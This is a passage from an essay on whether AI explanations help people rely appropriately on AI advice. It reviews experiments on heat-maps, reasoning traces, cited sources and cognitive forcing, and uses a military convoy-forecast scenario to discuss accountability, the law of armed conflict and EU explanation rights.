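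People who saw the inner workings of the simpler model were better at predicting its output, which suggests they understood it. They didn't follow it any more closely, though, and people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as a small one with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded them, which may have kept them from questioning the apartment's odd features.

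This result suggests that explanations can cause problems even when they are faithful. Participants saw the actual model, so their explanation was as faithful as possible. If the officer had a complete and true description of how the system turned 41 trucks into 0.8, she might spend her time following the arithmetic and never ask whether the trucks were there for the harvest.

### Clinicians and a biased model

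Those participants had no professional experience of the task. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), a trial published in the medical journal JAMA, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In some cases, they were also given a model's assessment. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model's assessment.

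The researchers had deliberately built biased versions of the model. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, whatever was wrong with them. The heat map then highlighted areas unrelated to pneumonia, so a careful reader had a chance to catch the fault.

| | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat-map | +4.4 points |
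| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat-map | −9.1 points |

The heat-maps may have helped slightly in both cases, but the improvement of about two points for the biased model could easily be chance. The quality of the model mattered far more, and the heat-maps didn't protect clinicians from a bad one.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose the faulty newsgroup classifier, but they had time and were looking for faults in a model, whereas a clinician reading about a patient is looking for a diagnosis. She may not realise that a red patch in the wrong place is evidence against the model, particularly if nobody has told her that models can fail in this way. A duty officer with a map of the depot would be in much the same position.

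### Explanations from language models

The evidence so far mostly concerns software that produced a label or a number. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) updated their 2024 synthesis with a study of generative AI only, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract 1,955 results. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. Some experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the people or the AI working separately, by 0.35, so combining the two evidently remains a problem even with better machines.

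Their finding about explanations differs from the one in 2024, because people now gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But the comparison is with people working alone, and when the AI is better than they are, anything that makes them more compliant will raise their score. The result therefore doesn't prove that explanations make people more discerning. In the officer's example, the explanation raised accuracy from 0.74 to 0.80 with the stronger machine, although it made her worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

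Vaccaro and colleagues also describe this analysis as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. AI that gives explanations may also differ from AI that doesn't in other ways, such as being newer. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the earlier findings on heat-maps and highlighted words apply to a model that writes paragraphs.

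In a controlled experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help, and varied whether the model's answers came with supporting details. People relied more on the model when it gave an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with older systems.

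Even the length of an explanation can change how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each one was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. An officer who gets three paragraphs about the bridge instead of one may feel surer of the forecast without having learned anything more about the convoy.

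Reasoning traces can help readers find errors in a model's argument. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests whether they do. Participants read a model's chain of reasoning, which sometimes contained a planted error, then rated their agreement with the output and their trust in the model. Agreement with the answer affected their trust most, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who missed the error often still reported high trust.

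Readers had particular trouble noticing missing steps. The researchers suggest that people fill such gaps themselves, as they do in conversation when somebody leaves an obvious premise unsaid. The commander's email would be exactly that kind of gap, which is a problem for the officer. If she already expects the enemy on the northern road, she will probably find the trace persuasive and supply whatever it lacks. These are ratings of trust, though, and she might still send a drone before acting on a trace she rated highly.

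Developers may also have little reason to make traces readable. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compares four kinds of text: the traces of the model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and traces that a program had checked for correctness. A hundred people, 25 for each kind, read five examples and rated how easy they were to follow. They found the checked traces easiest and R1's own traces hardest, but training on R1's traces improved other models the most. A developer who picks traces to make a model more accurate may therefore choose ones that are harder for the officer to follow.

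There is still little direct evidence on whether showing people a reasoning trace leads to better decisions than hiding it. Much of the research measures trust, confidence or mental effort, and Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments had no group that received only an answer. The experiment with four right and four wrong answers comes closer to testing this, because it pays people to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

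### Scoring the same decision three ways

Experiments disagree partly because researchers don't agree on what appropriate reliance is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure it and found three ways of scoring the same decision. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only whether the advice and the person's final decision were right. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which also considers the person's judgment before seeing the advice and counts only cases where that judgment differed from the advice. The other two used the dominance view, which measures whether the machine's influence left the person better or worse off.

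The choice of measure can greatly change the result. Suppose the system makes 20 wrong forecasts, and the officer writes down her own opinion before seeing each one. In 12 cases she has already made the same mistake, and she sticks with it. In the other 8 she was right, and after reading the forecast she keeps her opinion in 6 and adopts the forecast in 2. On the traditional view, she agreed with 14 of the 20 wrong forecasts, so her overreliance rate is 70%. The appropriateness view excludes the 12 shared mistakes, so she resisted wrong advice in 6 of 8 cases, or 75%.

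Both figures describe the same officer on the same nights. The traditional score attributes to the machine mistakes she would have made without it. But the appropriateness score doesn't measure the harm an explanation may do by stopping her from reconsidering a mistake that she and the machine share. This would happen if she had doubts about the northern road until she read three good reasons for it.

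Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. Suppose a decision-maker is wrong at first, then sees a correct forecast and changes her mind. Most people would call that a success. Under the traditional view, this is appropriate reliance, but under the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance", so someone collecting results on overreliance from different papers could easily count it as a failure.

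Asking people for a first opinion may affect what they do. Twenty of the 22 studies included a version in which people decided, saw the machine's advice and then decided again. This lets researchers see who changed their minds, but it also makes people think about the question before they see the machine's advice. At the headquarters, the alert usually comes first, so these results may make people look more careful than the officer's tired colleague would be on a night shift.

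Thirteen of the 22 studies measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, although an explanation that makes people reject good advice is a failure too. Twenty collected subjective ratings such as trust or confidence. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, so these ratings can't replace a count of right and wrong decisions. Seven studies found that the methods they tried improved appropriate reliance, five found that it got worse and six found no clear effect, but some of these methods had nothing to do with explanations.

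Reporting *a*, *r* and *w* separately would settle some of these disputes. Readers could then work out what would happen with a better or worse machine, or give more weight to the mistakes that matter most to them. It wouldn't settle whether to count the shared mistakes. That depends on whether the aim is to measure how often the officer is wrong or how often the machine caused her to be wrong.

### What experts might gain

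Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that these experiments were a weak test. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people, and nearly half the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies only simulated the AI. In the loan experiment, a correct decision earned a bonus of four cents, which gave participants little reason to study a credit score. An explanation is supposed to help a person compare the machine's reasons with what she already knows, and someone who knows nothing about lending can't make that comparison.

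The officer can check an explanation against local knowledge. If it mentions fuel trucks, she may remember that the harvest could account for them. If it relies on the farmer, her sergeant can tell her that the farmer has been wrong before. She will also have to live with the result, so she has more reason to read carefully.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), by Senoner and colleagues, reports experiments with factory workers who inspected products and radiologists who examined chest X-rays. Those who saw a heat-map with the machine's verdict did better than those who saw only the verdict. In an inspection task, the heat-map shows the expert where to look, and she can then check for a fault herself. In the 2026 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI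 than other participants did (p < 0.001), which suggests that results from the usual laboratory volunteers may be a poor guide to how professionals perform.

But the 2024 synthesis found no significant difference by type of participant. The clinicians in the JAMA trial were working on a familiar kind of case, and heat maps still did little to protect them from the biased model. Expertise probably helps most when the explanation points to something the expert can check immediately. The radiologist can look at the X-ray, but the officer can't see the depot, and her knowledge of the border may be out of date.

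Most of these experiments also lasted only minutes. Even if explanations don't improve individual decisions, an officer who reads them over fifty nights might learn that the system does badly whenever the southern road has no recent imagery. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops with experience. Explanations could be most valuable over these longer periods, though officers might also stop reading them.

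A headquarters could test its own system instead of relying on experiments with beer reviews. It could show old forecasts whose outcomes are known to officers who weren't there at the time, and include the explanation at random. A good system makes few mistakes, which makes the test harder to run. If the system is right 85% of the time, only 15 of 100 forecasts are wrong. With just 15 decisions about wrong forecasts in each group, one group could accept 60% of them and the other 85% by chance. The staff would need more officers or a larger share of wrong forecasts. With a larger share, however, officers who notice how often the system fails in the exercise may become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary night.

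## What makes an explanation worth checking

Explanations add little on average, but the factory inspectors and radiologists who saw heat-maps did better with them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory that could explain the difference. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets people verify the recommendation with less effort than solving the problem themselves. For a single decision, they think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the machine worked.

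### A drawn route and a list of factors

The main example is a maze. A machine reports that there is a way through and draws the route. Finding a route may mean trying dozens of dead ends, but anyone can follow a drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computing are like this. Working out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match may take an enormous search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once.

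Suppose solving a maze takes ten minutes, checking a route the machine has drawn takes one, and the machine is right 80% of the time. Someone who checks every route and solves the maze themselves only when the route is wrong spends 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 minutes on average and accepts none of the machine's mistakes.

Even a poor machine can help if people can recognise its right answers. Say the machine is right with probability *a*, and a person working alone is right with probability *h*. If she accepts every right answer from the machine and solves the rest herself, she is right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*. In an example from Fok and Weld, a machine that is right 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. This assumes that she checks perfectly and that the machine's failures are no harder for her than other cases.

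Suppose a machine forecasts that a borrower will default, and lists the applicant's income, credit score and debts with a weight for each. A loan officer can confirm the income, but nothing on the list shows whether this person will repay. If she disagrees with a weight, she has only compared her opinion with the machine's. Fok and Weld imagine two borrowers with identical applications, one who defaults and one who repays. The loan officer could not tell which was which from any explanation based on the forms.

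The same type of explanation can let people check one answer but not another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles the question. But if software highlights the enthusiastic phrases in a film review to show that the review is favourable, the reader may miss the last line, which calls the film terrible.

Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five, people and machine together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw just the machine's answer and its confidence. The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves when they already knew the results, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment. Later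 trials only partly support their finding, since the clinicians with the biased model could check the X-ray for themselves and still got little help from the heat-maps.

### When people bother to check

A checkable explanation is useful only if people check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat a person as choosing between doing the task alone, checking the machine's answer, and accepting it unchecked, by weighing the effort against the value of a right answer. On this view, overreliance is partly a choice, and it should fall when checking takes less effort or mistakes matter more. This might explain many of the earlier failures, because people have little reason to read the machine's argument if reading it takes as long as answering the question.

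Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached. The mazes were small (10 squares across), medium (25) or large (50). A simulated machine named the right exit 80% of the time, and when it was wrong, its route passed through a wall. Some participants saw only the machine's choice of exit, some saw the route drawn on the maze, and some got the route in words ("left, up, right").

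| Change | Estimated fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the route, small maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Drawing the route, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Drawing the route, large maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawing the route instead of describing it, large maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Paying 50 cents instead of 1 cent per right answer, large maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

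These figures are estimates from statistical models, not percentages, and zero means no change. The drawn route clearly helped only on the large mazes, which people found hardest to solve alone. Without a route, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. Difficulty therefore made people depend more on the machine and made a good explanation more useful.

The written directions contained the same route, but people had to trace each step onto the maze themselves. People given these directions accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. Another version coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true rate may not be zero.

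People also seem to know which explanations save them work. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants could spend part of their pay on an explanation, and they spent about 19 more credits out of 100 on a drawn route than on written directions.

The duty officer has far more at stake than 50 cents, which should make her more willing to check. But checking may be less reliable for her than it was with the mazes, which had certain answers and where anyone who looked at the explanation could always see the error. She may also have no time to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite 2021 research by Maia Jacobs and others, who found that clinicians were too busy to study the weighted factors behind predictions for individual patients. The clinicians asked instead for evidence that somebody had validated the tool.

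### Thinking before looking

A headquarters could also make the officer think about the question before she sees the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. In one version they had to decide before seeing the machine's suggestion and could then change their minds. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked a button. All three versions included an explanation, as did the ordinary versions, which showed the suggestion at once.

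The machine misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those who had to think first followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without the machine were right 49% of the time, so making people think first recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

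Across all the meals, though, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Rejecting right suggestions apparently offset what they gained by rejecting wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on language models with a similar result. Its three interventions reduced overreliance in some versions but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. This could be a bad trade for the officer, because wrongly rejecting a convoy forecast does four times as much harm as wrongly accepting one.

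Forcing lowered satisfaction less than the paper's abstract suggests. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system often was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Either difference could be due to chance. People did find the forcing versions more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, but this is a correlation and may only mean that trusting people check less.

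Buçinca and colleagues worried that their designs would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thought. When the machine was wrong, both people who enjoy it and people who don't got much better at finding the right ingredient. But only those who enjoy it clearly improved at the full task, which included finding the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. An officer who usually enjoys effortful thought may not when she is exhausted at three in the morning.

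### Knowing enough to object

Even someone who reads an explanation carefully needs something to compare it with. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a machine's predictions. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies.

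Participants overruled the machine for three main reasons. Some already had a strong intuition about the answer. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Some thought the machine weighted the facts wrongly, for instance by giving too little weight to age. Others noticed signs that the machine was unreliable on this kind of case. When people had no strong intuition and found nothing to object to, they tended to defer to the machine.

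Each participant saw two kinds of explanation. One gave the weight of each fact or word, calculated with LIME. The other showed the two most similar past cases, with the machine's prediction and the correct answer for each.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Machine alone, on the cases shown | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With the machine and weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
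| With the machine and past cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Copying the outcome of the most similar past case would have scored only 63% and 60%, so participants must have done some reasoning themselves. The weights seem to have interfered with this reasoning. One participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less", and several who had been right on their own abandoned their answer because the machine's reasons looked sensible. The past cases could show people that the machine had been wrong about somebody very similar, which is a much clearer warning than a bar chart with as many bars pointing left as right.

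But the past cases were sometimes worse than the weights. When the machine was right about someone's profession and the participant had originally been wrong, 72% ended up right with the weights and 58% with the past cases. With 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, these figures are only suggestive. They also differ from Haag's synthesis, which found no significant difference between types of explanation. A possible reason is that many displays of past cases leave out the machine's own mistakes. If the headquarters system shows the officer the crossing of 12 March, it should also show what it forecast that day.

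### Links that few people open

Language models can cite their sources, which seem like the easiest kind of account to check. Kim and colleagues found that explanations make people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. They also tested sources. Each participant saw a model's answers to eight yes-or-no questions, and half the answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting details, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often participants followed the answer.

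| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed right answers more often than wrong ones only when the answers came with sources. The top row looks strange because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers seemed more natural. Adding an explanation to the sources led people to follow more right answers, but it also removed most of the protection the sources gave against wrong ones.

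Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Even with a contradiction, people usually accepted the wrong answer. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

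Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the model was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, which could explain the difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and links to bad sources could make a wrong answer look credible.

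Studies from 2026 give little sign that people have started checking the sources AI systems cite. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system tested. With ChatGPT, which did best, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. People were still highly satisfied, even with a system whose references were less accurate. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), it is still unclear how designers should present sources so that people use them to judge whether an answer is true.

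People can also check badly. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance persisted. Participants who highly trusted the chatbot tended to check its answers by asking the same chatbot. The officer would be doing the same if she asked the language model whether its paragraph about the fuel trucks was correct. Her sergeant's check is different because it uses the drone image, which doesn't depend on the model.

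### The case against the recommendation

An explanation that supports only one answer can be accurate without showing that the answer is correct. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a machine has to name the nearest. Drawing a route to the exit it names shows that the route leads out, but not that the other two exits are farther away. They expect the drawing to help only if it shows the shortest route to each of the three exits.

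The officer has a similar problem because she must compare a convoy on the northern road with one on the southern road and with no convoy at all. Fok and Weld suggest that a system could present the evidence for and against several options without recommending any of them, which would keep the person involved in the decision. For the convoy, the screen might show that the trucks have stayed at the depot overnight, alongside a note that nobody has seen whether they are full.

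Giving the officer a case for each option is a plausible idea with little evidence behind it. Bansal and colleagues gave people the case for the runner-up as well as the top answer, and this helped no more than a confidence score. Reading three cases also takes longer than reading one, and the officer may still find each one convincing. The version most likely to help would include a fact that favours one option over another and show her where to check it.

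### Ten minutes with the convoy forecast

If the officer has only ten minutes to examine the account before deciding whether to give the order, how much of it she can test depends greatly on which of the five kinds it is.

| Account, most testable first | What she can do in ten minutes | Basis for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Count the trucks in the drone images and radio the patrol about the bridge | Experiments in which sources helped people reject wrong answers |
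| Statement of confidence | Look through the log of 50 similar forecasts, and see when a drone last covered the southern road | One small study of past cases shown with their outcomes, and inference |
| Reasoning trace | Redo a calculation, look for contradictions, and ask a local about the harvest | Mostly inference from mazes and from contradictory answers |
| Justification | Compare its claims with what she knows about the roads and the enemy | Evidence that supporting details make people accept wrong answers, and inference |
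| Explanation of the mechanism | Nothing without engineers and access to the network | Inference from experiments with weighted factors |

Provenance most deserves its place in an explanation. Kim and colleagues' participants took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a source, so ten minutes might be enough to check several reports, although a drone image may take longer to read than a web page. The statement of confidence comes second, but only if the headquarters keeps a log, because a figure such as "39 of the last 50" can't be checked without one.

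Ranking the trace above the justification is closer to a guess. A trace can leave out whatever decided the answer, and checking it line by line is slow and easy to get lost in. But it may include the harvest or the lack of imagery of the southern road, which a polished justification would probably omit. The justification would sometimes be quicker to test. If it depends on the southern road being too soft for trucks and the officer drove along it that morning, she can reject it in seconds.

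None of these experiments tested officers, a ten-minute limit or an event that hadn't happened yet. The last difference is probably the most important, because someone can prove that an exit is reachable by drawing the route, but no document can prove that a convoy will come. Most of what the officer can check could only expose a false report behind the forecast.

She should therefore start with whatever could rule out the forecast, which here is the bridge. If the patrol says it has collapsed, no convoy can cross it tonight, regardless of how the system reached 0.8. If the patrol says it is open, she still doesn't know whether anyone will use it, and she has perhaps eight minutes left to check the trucks.

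## The argument that no one should act without an account

With ten minutes and a radio, the duty officer may be able to rule the forecast out, but she probably won't learn how the system reached it. Many people think she may not move the company in that case, however good the forecast looks. Their argument doesn't depend on whether explanations improve decisions, so the disappointing experiments don't refute it. It goes roughly like this:

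1. Whoever makes a decision must answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision requires giving reasons for it.
3. "The machine said so" is not a reason.
4. So nobody may act on a recommendation that comes without an explanation.

### Where the argument breaks

The claim that whoever decides must answer for the decision has wide support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular arms, have affirmed that people must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. It can be harder to say who decided, which complicates the claim but doesn't refute it. INSS describes authority spreading across designers, commanders and operators as systems become more autonomous. If an engineer set the convoy system to raise an alert at 0.7, and a general ordered every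 headquarters to respond to alerts, the officer shares responsibility with both of them.

"Answering" for a decision can mean accepting the consequences or giving reasons. A captain whose ship runs aground while he is asleep may lose his command even if nobody can fault anything he did. The officer could likewise answer for an unguarded town by resigning, but the townspeople would still want to know why she left them unguarded. So answering usually does require reasons, but they have to be reasons for what she did, which are different from the system's reasons for its forecast.

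The weakest premise is that "the machine said so" is not a reason. It is a poor reason on its own, as "the sergeant said so" would be to someone who knew nothing about the sergeant, but the officer can usually say more. She can tell an inquiry that a convoy followed 39 of the last 50 forecasts near this value, that the patrol found the bridge open, and that missing a convoy would have done four times the harm of leaving the town when no convoy came. These are good reasons for moving the company, even though they don't explain how the network arrived at 0.8.

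Courts accept evidence of reliability as a reason to act. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a police dog's good results in training or certification can give officers grounds to search a vehicle when the dog signals drugs. The defendant may challenge the dog's training, but nobody has to explain how the dog recognised the smell.

A defender could strengthen the premise by claiming that a machine's output never counts as a reason unless one knows how the machine reached it. The conclusion would then follow, but the police dog example suggests that this premise is false. The weaker premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. This is easy to miss because "account" can be read in two ways. If it covers anything that gives the officer grounds to believe the forecast, including a log of past results, then she shouldn't act without one, and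 hardly anyone would disagree. But the argument hasn't shown that she needs an account in the narrower sense of a description of how the machine reached this particular forecast.

The officer also needs a reason to stay in the town, and "the machine gave no explanation" is not much better than "the machine recommended it". She would need a further reason, such as that the forecast relied on a farmer who had been wrong before.

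William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, gives a better argument for examining how an AI system reaches its answers. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a list of ten questions about unexplainable military AI, he asks whether good test results are enough. A system may reach right answers for wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce disastrous answers. The network that had learned to recognise the good camera would be an example. This risk is a serious reason for engineers to investigate a system before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't show that every officer needs an explanation of every forecast.

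### What the law of armed conflict asks of a commander

Moving a company onto a road is not an attack, so the rules on choosing targets don't apply to it yet. Suppose the company arrives and the system recommends a line of trucks as a target. The commander must now distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military.

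Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets a precaution as "feasible" if the harm it spares civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or missed targets. He mentions that an operator can catch the system's mistakes by tracing how it classified a target or by checking the reliability of the data. On this reading, the commander has a duty to find out why the system nominated the trucks only if doing so would catch enough mistakes to justify the delay.

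The precautions she has to take therefore depend on how accurate the system is. If two in every ten people nominated are civilians, a precaution that halves the errors spares one person in every ten nominated. If only one in a hundred is a civilian, the same precaution spares one person in every two hundred, and a long delay is harder to justify.

Knowing the system's reasons can still help the commander judge whether an error rate applies. The trucks are lawful targets because they carry fuel to enemy forces, but the system may have picked them by what Wolf calls *proxy features*, signs that tend to accompany a lawful target, such as driving at night without lights. If someone has measured how often such signs are wrong, she may not need to know what they are. But if she knows, she may realise that farmers also drive at night during the harvest, so an error rate measured in the spring may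 no longer apply.

Someone also has to decide how many signs are enough. In one of Wolf's examples, if every sign is required, only one nomination in a hundred is wrong, but the system misses half the real targets. Requiring only nine-tenths of the signs finds more targets but endangers more civilians. Whoever sets that threshold needs a reason for it, and an explanation of why the system nominated these trucks would not provide one.

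The case for requiring reasons is much stronger when the commander weighs harm to civilians. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, explains that the legal standard is what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, and warns that commanders can come to rely on numbers instead of this judgment. Some armed forces use a *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher approval. An early casualty estimate can also bias a commander's judgment towards it, even after new information suggests a different figure.

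Dorsey goes too far in claiming that algorithms leave no room for uncertainty, since the convoy forecast is a probability. But whether destroying the fuel is worth three civilian lives is a judgment, not a fact that a system could get right 39 times out of 50. If the screen shows only "proportionate", the commander has nothing to weigh. To judge for herself, she needs to know who is near the road and what the enemy would do with the fuel.

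The recommendation to move the company also combines a forecast with a trade-off between the town and the convoy. The officer may be able to accept the forecast without knowing its origin. She shouldn't accept an unexplained trade-off from a machine, but she doesn't have to, because she can make the trade-off herself.

Writers on this subject often require commanders to understand the system, which is different from knowing why it produced a particular output. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) holds that responsible commanders use weapons whose purpose, capabilities and limitations they understand. An article in *JUSTICE* about Israel's Fire Weaver system says commanders should sufficiently understand how to work with it. An officer could learn all of this on a course months before the system issues a particular alert.

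Boothby puts much of the burden on the state. Governments must review new weapons for legality, and he thinks commanders are entitled to assume that the systems issued to them are lawful to use within their documented limits. He leaves open whether tests can replace explanation, but expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. On a scale of zero to ten, a system advising on the use of nuclear weapons might need a ten. The entitlement doesn't extend to individual targets, so a commander can't infer from her government's approval of the software that particular trucks are military.

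### Answering for it afterwards

The US Department of Defense adopted a "traceable" principle for AI in 2020. Under this principle, staff should understand the technology as far as their work requires, and developers should leave records that others can inspect, including records of the data they used. The principle mainly helps people reconstruct a decision later, and doesn't require a reason for each output before anyone acts.

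That possibility came up in Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026, for which the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (2026). One of them, Joe Chapa of the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, addressed whether anyone can audit these decisions afterwards.

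The question was topical because of a US strike in February on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which Iranian state media say killed at least 168 children. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that some Democrats in Congress want to know whether AI was partly at fault. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI to make them.

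According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the Minab strike and an aborted military operation. Their letter cites public reports that a targeting platform had used outdated geographical data at Minab, but the material they released doesn't independently establish this. If the reports are right, investigators would mainly need to know which map the system used and how old it was. A record of the map's source and date would show this. It might also have helped the commander, since anyone could have seen from the date that the map was old.

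Investigators would have time, which the officer's staff may not have had, to rerun the convoy system without the commander's email. But investigators can't give her a reason she didn't have that night. If she approved the order in four seconds without opening a report, a good log will show that she did.

### What the person affected is owed

In civilian life, the person demanding reasons is often the person affected by the decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor risk. European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what this right means.

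The Court held that the agency must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then balances the two sides' interests.

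The phone company wanted to know whether the customer would pay, and it could judge how far to rely on the score from the agency's past accuracy. That record couldn't help the customer, who needed to know whether the agency had her income wrong and what she could dispute. So a system can be accurate enough for the company to use while giving the customer no way to contest a mistake.

The ruling doesn't require anyone to trace what happens inside a network. The agency could rerun the model with a higher income to see how the score changes, as an engineer can with the convoy forecast. But the agency has to describe what it actually did, so a plausible story won't satisfy the Court.

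Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to obtain, from the organisation that uses an AI system, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits.

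Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether it already applies. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a claimant would be unwise to count on it before December 2027.

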